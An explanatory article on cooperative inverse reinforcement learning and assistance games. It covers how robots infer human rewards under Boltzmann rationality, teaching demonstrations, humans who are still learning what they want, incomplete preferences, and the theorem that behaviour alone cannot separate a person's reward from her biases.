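# Learning human values from imperfect behaviour in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

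## What does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assume about the human?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without being told what she wants. She knows her own goal, but the machine has to infer it from what she does and is rewarded only for serving it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people value. Later papers usually call a model of this kind an assistance game.

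Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is motivated by the fact that people are bad at writing goals down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again forever. CIRL makes learning the objective part of the robot's job, instead of relying on the designer to write a better one.

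### Reward functions, inverse reinforcement learning and Bayes' rule

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen in a task, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning, an agent sees the state of the world, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Planning starts from the reward function and finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this process, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

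Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, because many reward functions fit the same actions. A learner can handle this by assigning probabilities to the possible reward functions and updating them with Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the observation if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood).

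Suppose a robot thinks a woman is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. It assumes that a coffee-lover picks coffee nine times in ten and a tea-lover picks it two times in ten. If she picks coffee, the posterior probability that she prefers it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. This calculation takes as given the robot's assumptions about how her preferences produce her behaviour, and different assumptions can lead to a different conclusion from the same choice.

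### The game

A CIRL game has two players, the human and the robot, and these parts:

- a set of world states, which both players see;
- a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one and stays fixed throughout;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
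- a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and reward parameter θ. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot always aims to maximise reward according to the human's θ, so watching her drink coffee every morning gives it a reason to make her coffee without making it want coffee itself.

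An optimal solution to a CIRL game is a pair of policies that together earn the most expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, not on the rest of the history. This is because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't, so the past can affect future reward only through the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

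In their worked example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two staples (0,2), one paperclip and one staple (1,1), or two paperclips (2,0), where the first number counts paperclips. The robot then acts alone and makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start.

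Suppose the human's policy is to make (0,2) when θ is below 1/3, (1,1) when it is in the middle third and (2,0) when it is above that. If the robot sees (0,2), the likelihood of that action is 1 for every θ below 1/3 and 0 for every other θ, so Bayes' rule leaves a uniform posterior on [0, 1/3), whose mean is 1/6. The reward is linear in θ, so the expected reward of each option equals its reward at the mean. Since no further evidence will arrive, the robot acts as if θ = 1/6. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 at that value, compared with 50 for the even mix and 15 for 90 paperclips.

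### Knowing θ and knowing her policy

That calculation requires the human to know which side of 1/3 her θ falls on, and the robot to know her thresholds. Either condition can fail without the other, though the two are easily lumped together as "the human is rational". She may know exactly what she wants but act on it in ways the robot has never seen. Or she may still be learning what she likes, as in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), while the robot understands how she experiments.

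The game's definition includes the assumption that the human observes θ, but the assumption that the robot knows her policy comes in only when someone solves the game. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before she sees θ, which assumes that a designer could program both of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) shows that the players have to agree even on what her signals mean. In its example, a human has a blue button and a red button, and wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object is the natural code, but pressing blue for the red object works equally well as long as both players use that code. A robot with the wrong code fetches the wrong object every time, however well the human knows what she wants.

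Most later work still assumes, in some form, that the human's policy is known. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes that CIRL and two related models treat everything that determines this policy, including the human's biases, as known beforehand, except the reward. In practice, the robot needs a human model that gives the probability of each action she might take, given θ and the situation. This probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house whose plan the assistant cannot see. They found that the best human models combined imitation of human play with a planning search. The assistant reduced the number of actions that real players needed, but the setting was favourable because the goal was a definite arrangement of blocks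 that the player could look at.

### Boltzmann rationality

People do not always pick the best action, and the usual way to admit this is to assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational. She chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)),

where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and θ is the true parameter. The rationality parameter β says how closely her choices follow her reward (the CIRL paper writes λ). At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability.

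In the office-supplies game, suppose θ = 0.2 and the human considers only the two items she makes herself. Two staples are then worth 1.6, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 0.4. With β = 1 she chooses these options 54, 30 and 16 per cent of the time, respectively. With β = 5 she makes two staples 95 per cent of the time. The robot's inference depends on the β it assumes. If it sees her make two staples and takes her for a perfect maximiser, it concludes that θ is below 1/2 and acts on a mean of 1/4. If it assumes β = 1, it can't rule out any value of θ, and its posterior mean is about 0.35. It still makes 90 staples, but expects to gain less from them. If it assumes β = 0, it learns nothing and makes 50 of each.

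*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. If we fix how far the human's choices fall short of the best on average and assume nothing else about her, we get the Boltzmann distribution, with one β for each size of shortfall. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which describes this distribution as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, derives it from axioms. The central axiom is that her relative preference between two actions does not depend on what else is available.

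Neither derivation shows that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of noisy choice are equally plausible, and argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of their limits. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects more specifically that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. A single β can represent errors that vary at random around the best action, but not biases, which push choices in the same direction each time.

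Boltzmann rationality still assumes that the human knows θ. The formula uses her true θ, so at every β she values each action correctly and then chooses with some randomness. A β close to zero describes someone who knows exactly what she wants but hardly acts on it. The model can't describe a woman whose θ is 0.2, so that she actually prefers staples, but who wrongly thinks she prefers paperclips. She will make paperclips again and again, but for any β of zero or more, the formula never makes paperclips more likely than staples when θ is 0.2.

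Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption that the human chooses optimally. Their human may be Boltzmann-rational, or follow any other known rule that turns the values of her actions into choices. Their method still assumes that she is a "full information agent" and exploits this.

### Choosing a worse action in order to teach

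Standard IRL assumes the human is an expert who acts as though no robot were watching. In the office-supplies game, this expert makes (0,2) when θ is below 1/2 and (2,0) when it is above. She would make (1,1) only when θ is exactly 1/2, where all three options tie.

Now suppose she considers what the robot will do next. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and their total reward is 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and their total reward is 51 whatever θ is. These rewards are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, making two paperclips becomes better than making one of each above θ = 51/92, about 0.554. In the optimal equilibrium, she therefore makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92.

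When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and the mixed pair is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making the mixed pair. But her choice leads the robot to produce goods worth 50 instead of 45.9. An observer who scored only her own turn would call the mixed pair a mistake, even though it is her best choice. So an action counts as a mistake here only if another available action would have served her true reward better and teaching the robot does not explain the choice.

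Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the general conclusion that expert demonstration is not always the human's best response, even to a robot that expects an expert. We should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption that the robot's learning depends on. This is harmless in this game because a robot that takes (1,1) to mean that θ is exactly 1/2 makes 50 of each, which is also the right choice for every other θ in the interval.

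How much teaching helps depends on how reliable the human is. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* describes a simulated kitchen where a robot must infer which of four recipes the human has in mind. It compares a robot running standard IRL with a human who ignored its inferences to a robot that interpreted the human's actions as teaching, paired with a human who taught. The table gives the share of meals made correctly.

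| Human | Standard IRL | Teaching human, robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, noise in the human's actions hides most of what the human is trying to teach. The robot in these simulations also had the right model of the human, so the results measure what teaching can achieve when the known-policy assumption holds.

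Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a grid. A simulated human steered for the first half of the task while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random position and acted on the reward it had inferred. The researchers measured regret, which is the reward the robot would have collected had it known θ, minus what it did collect. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards in each condition, demonstrations designed to teach beat expert demonstrations on every measure. An expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, whereas a teacher visited both valuable areas, which gave the robot more information about rewards across the grid.

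They then varied the β that the robot assumed but kept the same teaching human. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. With β near zero, the robot treats her path as random and learns nothing from it. With β very large, it expects the single best path, and since many different rewards share that path, she cannot show it which one is hers. Assuming some noise lets the robot learn from more of her choices. The result suggests that the most useful β for a robot to assume need not be the one that best describes the human. It is not evidence that people are noisy, because the demonstrator was an algorithm that was given θ.

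### The assumption in 2026

Two papers from July 2026 make progress on solving assistance games, and both assume that the human observes θ.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies cases where one well-chosen action can reveal the goal completely. In its example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, starting with two already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, so she places a block at the side.

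A robot running standard IRL assumes that a perfect builder of A would certainly do this, while a perfect builder of B would do it half the time, since B can start either way. If its prior probability for A was b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b). For b below 1/3, that is still under one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if she had started on top. Nothing she can do gets her the shape she wants, and assuming a higher β does not help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

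Teaching removes the ambiguity of a side placement. A human who wants B and knows that the robot is watching can start on top without losing any reward, so a block on the side can signal A. In the limit of perfect rationality, a robot that expects her to reason this way becomes certain of A after one such block. The exact solution covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the human's reward. It also assumes that the human knows which shape she wants. If she is undecided between A and B, she has no goal to signal, and the robot would read her first block as a firm decision.

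Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human's preference, θ, change from round to round. In each round the human observes the current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the reward. They measure success against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, where the human's policy maps each θ to an action. Their algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what that pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

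The assistant in this model does not start out knowing the human's policy. It learns how to respond from the rewards it observes, which give it much more information than a robot has when it must infer her satisfaction from her behaviour. The human must follow a prescribed learning algorithm that uses her knowledge of θ to calculate what every alternative would have earned. The model therefore assumes less about what the assistant knows of her policy, without relaxing the assumption that she knows her own preferences.

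### Why theorists keep it

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ partly because this makes the game easier to solve. To solve a CIRL game as an ordinary POMDP, a planner must consider every rule that maps the human's possible goals to her actions. With four actions and two recipes there are 16 such rules; with ten recipes there are more than a million. Malik and colleagues avoid this search by using the fact that the human knows θ. For each recipe, their planner works out what each action is worth to her and predicts what she will do, so it only has to search over the robot's own actions at each step. If she doesn't know θ, there is more hidden information. A researcher's retrospective on LessWrong, *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, explains that CIRL has one hidden variable, generally of low dimension, whereas with a human who is still learning, her entire state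 of belief is hidden, and it depends on everything she has experienced.

Assuming that the human knows her own objective also provides a benchmark. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the "simplest base case" of an assistance game and said that its equilibria are mainly useful for finding the limits of communication. If part of the objective stays hidden from the robot even when the human knows it perfectly and the two coordinate perfectly, then more interaction or more information is needed before anyone deploys the system. The regret that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues bound is similar, since it is measured against the best policy from θ to actions, which a person could follow only if she can see θ.

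When asked how realistic it is that the human observes θ, Hadfield-Menell called the model "wrong but perhaps useful" and said that how wrong it is depends on what θ represents. If θ is what the human would really want overall, roughly what moral philosophers mean by welfare, it may well stay fixed as the model requires, but it is hard to believe that she can observe it at the start. She can plausibly observe θ if it is how she feels today, but then it will not stay fixed.

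## What if the human does not know what she wants?

CIRL assumes that the human can observe θ, which can fail in two ways. She may have a true reward that she has yet to discover, like someone who has to try coffee to learn whether she likes it. Or she may have no complete reward. She has clear preferences about familiar situations, none about many others, and some that conflict, so anyone who wants a single "true" reward has to construct it from these. A robot can help her discover an existing reward by giving her things to try, but if her preferences are incomplete, its questions and offers may also shape what she ends up wanting.

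### Learning a reward by experience

Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the CIRL game so that neither player observes θ. Both players still receive the same reward after each step, but only the human sees how large it was. CIRL is the special case in which she learns θ from the first reward she sees.

In one of Chan's examples, a human drinks either tea or coffee every morning. One gives her a reward of 1 and the other gives her 0, but neither she nor the robot knows which. Making the drink herself reduces her reward by 0.1. Each morning the robot can make one of the drinks before she wakes up, or leave the choice to her.

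If she knew her favourite, the robot should watch for one morning and then make the same drink every day. But if she doesn't know it, her first choice is a guess, and a robot that copies it forever earns her an average of 0.5 a day, because the guess is wrong half the time. She would get 0.9 a day with no robot, since she learns which drink she prefers from one taste and can then make it herself. The best robot makes her a drink on the first day so that she finds out what she likes, lets her make her own on the second, and then copies that second choice, which earns 1 a day from then on. The copying robot does worse than no robot only because it copies a choice she made before tasting either drink.

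To make this harder version of the game solvable, Chan reduces it to a POMDP by limiting how much she can remember.

### The assistive multi-armed bandit

Chan and colleagues developed this idea into the assistive multi-armed bandit. An ordinary multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, each with its own unknown average payout. The player pulls one arm per round and has to balance trying new arms against using the one that looks best. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

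1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards she saw.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may or may not be the one she suggested.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the reward.

Regret here is the best arm's average payout minus the pulled arm's average payout, summed over all rounds. A team is consistent if its regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

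If she knows the payouts and only occasionally suggests the wrong arm, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most often, and its expected total regret stays finite however long they play. In an ordinary bandit, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, even for a player who sees the reward from every pull. Helping her is therefore easier than playing the bandit yourself, but it is at least as hard if she is still learning what she wants.

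Proposition 2 shows that it is still possible under a weak condition, namely if she suggests the arm with the best average to date more often than any other. Throughout the game, the robot sets aside some rounds for trying every arm, though these take up a smaller and smaller share of the total. In all other rounds it pulls the arm she has suggested most often. The trial rounds give her enough experience of each arm to make her averages accurate, and counting her suggestions removes the effect of her random slips.

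If the robot skips the trial rounds and only copies her most frequent choice, an early error can become permanent. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, which she knows, and the other gives 1 four times in five and otherwise nothing, which she doesn't know. If she tries the unknown arm once and gets nothing, which has a one in five chance of happening, her average for that arm is zero, so she asks for the safe one. Once she asks for the safe arm and the robot pulls it in the same round, they never switch, because she learns nothing more about the other arm and each new request adds to the safe arm's lead. They then get 0.3 less per round, on average, than the other arm would give. Proposition 4 proves that this kind of failure can happen when the human always asks for the arm that has done best so far and the robot pulls the one she has asked for most.

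Collecting more data does not fix this. The random noise in Boltzmann rationality averages out over many choices, but a learner's early bad luck affects what she experiences next. A robot that treats her mistakes as random noise therefore becomes more confident that the wrong arm is best as the rounds go by.

Proposition 5 concerns a person who learns badly but is easy to help. Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, and her rule is "win-stay-lose-shift": she suggests the last arm again if it gave a 1 and a random other arm if it gave a 0. Alone, she would do poorly, because she abandons even the best arm whenever it gives a 0. But a robot that knows her rule can work out every reward, because she suggests the last arm again only when it gave a 1. The robot can then play the bandit as if it saw the rewards itself, and the team matches the best regret that any player could achieve.

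The robot can help her more when her suggestions reveal more about her rewards. A person who learned well but explored partly at random could be harder to help, because the robot would find it harder to tell why she chose an arm. In simulations, Chan and colleagues measured how much the first five suggestions revealed about which arm was best. Regret with assistance tended to be lower when they revealed more (correlation −0.82). But the robot can use this information only if it knows the rule she follows, since someone who already knew the payouts might also switch arms by mistake.

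### What happens when the robot ignores her learning

Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated humans playing a four-armed bandit for 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. They compared robots that correctly modelled how the human learned with robots that assumed she already knew the reward probabilities and chose the best arm except for occasional random picks.

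They first tested inference alone. The robot watched the human make five choices and formed a posterior over the four payout probabilities. Its score was the log-density that this posterior gave to the true values. A uniform prior scores 0, so a negative score means that watching her made the robot's estimate worse. They then measured how much assistance changed her total reward over the 50 rounds.

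| How the simulated human learns | Log-density, right model | Log-density, "she knows" | Change in reward, right model | Change in reward, "she knows" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: best arm so far, with one choice in ten at random | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
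| Upper-credible-limit (UCL): favours arms that might be very good, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to optimal | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The harm is clearest with the ε-greedy learner. When the robot assumed she knew her own reward, it ended up with a worse estimate than it started with, and its help lowered her score by almost 4 points out of a possible 50. With the right model of her, its help raised her score by about 2 points.

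The UCL learner is the exception. She gained 1.28 even from a robot that assumed she knew the payouts, even though the robot's estimate of the payouts was worst in her case. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, since one covers five choices and the other a whole game. But a robot doesn't need accurate estimates of all four arms to help, and it may be enough to steady her choices around a good one. This exception matters because UCL was the one strategy on the list that researchers had used to model how people play bandits. The simulations therefore show that assuming she knows her reward can do harm, but not how much it would harm real people.

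The Gittins learner lost a little even when the robot had the right model. She was already playing almost perfectly, and the robots' training only approximated the best way to help.

A robot that knows the human is learning may still fail to help her if it has the wrong idea of how she learns. The ε-greedy human lost reward whenever the robot assumed she learned in some other way, including a loss of 2.18 when it expected Thompson sampling. But a robot trained to help ε-greedy learners also helped the win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson and UCL learners.

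Chan and colleagues also tried a version where the robot starts each round by either pulling an arm itself or letting the human pull one. The trained robots first pulled arms evenly to give her experience, then let her choose for a while, and finally kept pulling the arm she seemed to prefer. The same plan worked in the tea-and-coffee game. Only robots whose model allowed for her learning included the first stage, since a human who already knows θ doesn't need the experience.

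A learner may also be biased in how she judges her experiences. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a human who learns from her rewards but weighs losses more heavily than gains and exaggerates small probabilities. The robot knew this bias exactly and saw which kind of reward came up each time. When the riskier arm was better, the robot's help raised the average return from 81.98 to 84.12, though the gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the robot's help lowered the return from 161.41 to 159.18, because her caution already favoured the better arm.

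### When the true reward has to be constructed

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* that human values are often unlike the payouts in a bandit, which exist whether or not anyone has pulled the arms. People have partial models of the world with clear preferences inside them, and what they say they want simplifies whichever model they have in mind at the time. Their "true" reward would have to come from some process that combines these models.

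Armstrong illustrates the difference with a short exchange. An AI asks a human what she really wants, and she says money. It asks if she is sure, and she says yes. If the AI assumes that she knows her true reward, it sets out to maximise her money, since she had a chance to correct herself and didn't. If it assumes that her reward still has to be constructed, it keeps probing, perhaps by asking how she would feel about being rich if there were nothing to buy and everyone despised her. Armstrong accepts that the construction may still fail, but the AI will at least have investigated further. He also accepts that assuming she knows her reward is harmless in many circumstances, and expects disaster only when a system takes that assumption to the extreme.

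However, the example assumes both that she knows θ and that her words report it reliably. Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that she values money for its own sake, and that someone who does would say "money" 99 per cent of the time. If it thinks that other people would say "money" only 1 per cent of the time, her first answer raises the probability to about 92 per cent. If it thinks they would say so 80 per cent of the time, because people often name money when they mean what it buys, the probability rises only to about 12 per cent. In the second case, the robot has good reason to keep asking, even if it believes that she knows θ perfectly. So a better model of the human would prevent at least part of the disaster in Armstrong's example.

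However, a better human model can't tell the robot what she wants if she hasn't formed a preference. She may never have considered whether she would want to be rich but despised, and the robot's question may lead her to form a view. Answering the question then adds to her preferences as well as informing the robot about them.

### Preferences with gaps in them

Economists call preferences complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this requirement from an assistance game. The human has several utility functions, such as one for income and one for free time. If one option is better on both, she chooses it. If each is better on one, the two are incomparable and she may decline to choose.

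Incomparable options differ from options that are too close to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples, one option scores 9.1 on the first utility and 8.88 on the second, while another scores 9.47 and 3.05. The human keeps both because neither scores higher on both utilities, even though their scores on the second are far apart.

Benavoli and colleagues then ask what happens if someone forces her to choose. They suppose that she combines her utilities with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and that w varies a little each time around an average t. The probability that she chooses x over y is then approximately

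Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y on the two utilities, τ measures how much her weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability.

Suppose job x scores 3 higher than job y on income but 2 lower on free time, her average weight is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. The formula gives Φ(1), so she chooses x about 84 per cent of the time. If x scored 3 higher on income and 2 higher on free time, she would choose it almost every time.

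A robot that assumes a single utility can model her choices only as one ranking plus noise, so it treats the 16 per cent as error and concludes that she prefers x and occasionally slips. But neither choice is a mistake, since no other option would have served her better on both utilities. We could call one of them a mistake only by measuring it against a single reward. Unlike someone who is still learning, who switches less as she gains experience, this woman will keep switching however well she knows both jobs.

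The misreading can affect who makes the final decision. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a person whose choices look noisy is never the best action for a robot that is certain of her reward. Forcing her to choose can therefore lead such a robot to overrule her when she has made no error. If she can say that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better on all her utilities. This is somewhat weaker than the result for complete preferences, though the paper describes it as recovering that result. With one utility and a rational human, deferring is always the best action for an uncertain robot, but with several utilities the robot may find deferring and acting incomparable.

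Benavoli and colleagues apply the argument to training language models, where people usually have to pick the better of two answers, and conclude that this procedure is flawed from the start. The proof shows how forced choices could mislead a learner, but the size of the problem depends on how often people face answers they can't compare.

### Can an unknown θ stand for a constructed reward?

A defender of CIRL can reply that the robot can still be uncertain about a reward the human constructs. Let θ be the reward she would settle on if she finished constructing it. Neither player observes θ, but the robot can assign probabilities to its possible values and treat her answers as evidence, so it has a reason to keep probing. This brings Armstrong's example close to Chan's game of tea and coffee.

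The parameter θ does not have to be a single scale of value. Laidlaw and colleagues note that reward parameters can represent any information that encodes the shared goal. Benavoli and colleagues use Bayesian updating to learn two hidden utility functions from 100 simulated choices, in which the human could keep both options if they were incomparable. The posterior recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that don't affect her choices. A robot can therefore learn incomplete preferences by ordinary Bayesian updating, as long as its hypotheses include them.

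But the reply assumes that there is one view she would settle on. If what she concludes depends on whether she is asked about money or friendship first, the robot cannot estimate "what she would settle on" until someone decides which order counts. A robot that chooses the questions could then influence the answer it is supposed to learn.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the more basic objection that assuming human values take the form of a utility function is already a value judgement, presented as a modelling choice. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, there are no right weights for a robot to discover. Using several utilities only postpones the problem. When the robot has to act, it must weigh them against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask the human, and Spizzirri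 argues that asking about every decision does not scale.

This objection is strongest against a robot that makes many decisions alone. It is weaker when one person is choosing between two jobs, since the robot can show her both and let her decide. The claim that no correct weights exist also depends on Berlin being right. Someone who thinks people can compare such values, but find it difficult, can still treat the weights as unknown.

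### Assistants that help people work out what they want

Two papers from 2026 implement this reply in working systems. In both, a simulated user becomes aware of her preferences during a conversation, but the researchers set those preferences in advance.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) represents what a user wants as a tree that runs from vague to specific. She may at first know only that she wants a poem with an animal in it. If the assistant shows her a draft about a dog, she may realise that she wants the animal to be a pet, and she has to realise this before she can discover that she wants a cat. She can't ask for anything she has not yet discovered. The researchers trained two small language models by rewarding them for each preference the user discovered, with a penalty for long replies.

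The trained models uncovered about 10 per cent more than the best alternatives, in conversations that were about a third shorter. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, participants were more satisfied and finished sooner. Instructing untrained models to help users discover their preferences improved one model because it offered concrete options, but made another worse because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Armstrong advises probing further, which is unlikely to help if it means asking her again what she wants when she doesn't know. His question about being rich and despised is more promising because it gives her a specific case to react to.

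Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, divide the features of a product according to what a person needs before she can form a preference. She can state a price limit when asked, but she may need to see examples before she knows which neckline she likes, or hear an explanation before she can choose between two fabrics. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and all of them requested examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples, and in 75 per cent after an explanation. These figures don't show whether the examples revealed a preference that people already had or created a new one.

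The same researchers then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who needed this kind of help. An assistant succeeded if the user chose a target item, which the researchers took from a real person's purchases or ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 per cent of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but the pair succeeded only 27.6 per cent of the time when the user had to develop them in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57 per cent when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7 per cent when some required examples or explanations. None of the models explained technical features without being asked.

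Because the target is fixed, this test counts a conversation as a failure if it leads the user to a different sweater that she would like just as much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their assistant can bring out only what the user is already disposed to want, whereas people who start with no direction may construct their preferences from whatever the assistant shows them. That would give the assistant more influence over the result, which neither simulation can measure because the simulated users can't be talked into wanting something else.

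## Can behaviour alone show which actions are mistakes?

Suppose the human has a definite reward and knows what it is, but sometimes acts against it. A robot watching her then has to work out both what she wants and how her wants lead to her actions. In the office-supplies game, the robot already had a model of the second. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, a robot cannot learn both from her behaviour, however much of it the robot sees.

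### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The human's planner includes all of her biases and mistakes. It plays the same role as the human model, except that the robot has to learn it. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

Take a woman who always picks A when she can have A or B. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

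- she prefers A, and her planner picks the option with the higher reward;
- she prefers B, and her planner picks the option with the lower reward;
- she has no preference, and her planner picks A whatever the rewards are.

All three explanations predict that she will pick A, so watching her do it a thousand more times does not make any of them more likely relative to the others. But which one is true affects what a robot should choose on her behalf. It should pick A if she is rational, B if she is perfectly anti-rational, and either if she has no preference.

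Opposite rewards can both plausibly explain a single decision, even though nobody is anti-rational about everything. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he holds the two cards. For this one hand, the second reward is the exact negative of the first.

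Both explanations fit the same call because each assumes Alice believes something different about Bob's cards. Behaviour doesn't fully reveal an agent's beliefs either, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's model of the world can't be inferred from its behaviour. We could watch Alice play when she knows what Bob holds, but to learn from that we would still have to assume something about how her wants affect her play.

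### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem assumes the robot has more information than any real robot would have. It knows the environment completely and knows what the human would do in every state. Her policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but this is not much of a restriction because a state can include her whole history. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner.

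Under these conditions, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. So even complete knowledge of her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of two other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences it represents, so this ambiguity is harmless. Different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. This remedy depends on the agent being optimal. If the planner is unknown, the agent's behaviour in each new environment is still compatible with every reward.

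Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result on corrupted reward signals to show how much regret this ignorance could lead to. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. In the choice between A and B, the largest possible regret is 2, which the robot incurs if it picks an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A robot that always picks A risks this regret, while one that flips a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less. So with no assumptions about her planner, the robot can minimise its worst-case expected regret by ignoring everything she did and flipping a coin.

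The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To update on her policy, the robot needs the likelihood

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. This is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Suppose the robot considers only the rational and anti-rational planners, is 95 per cent sure that she is rational, and has no idea whether she prefers A or B. After watching her pick A, it will be 95 per cent sure that she prefers A. That number comes entirely from its assumption about her rationality.

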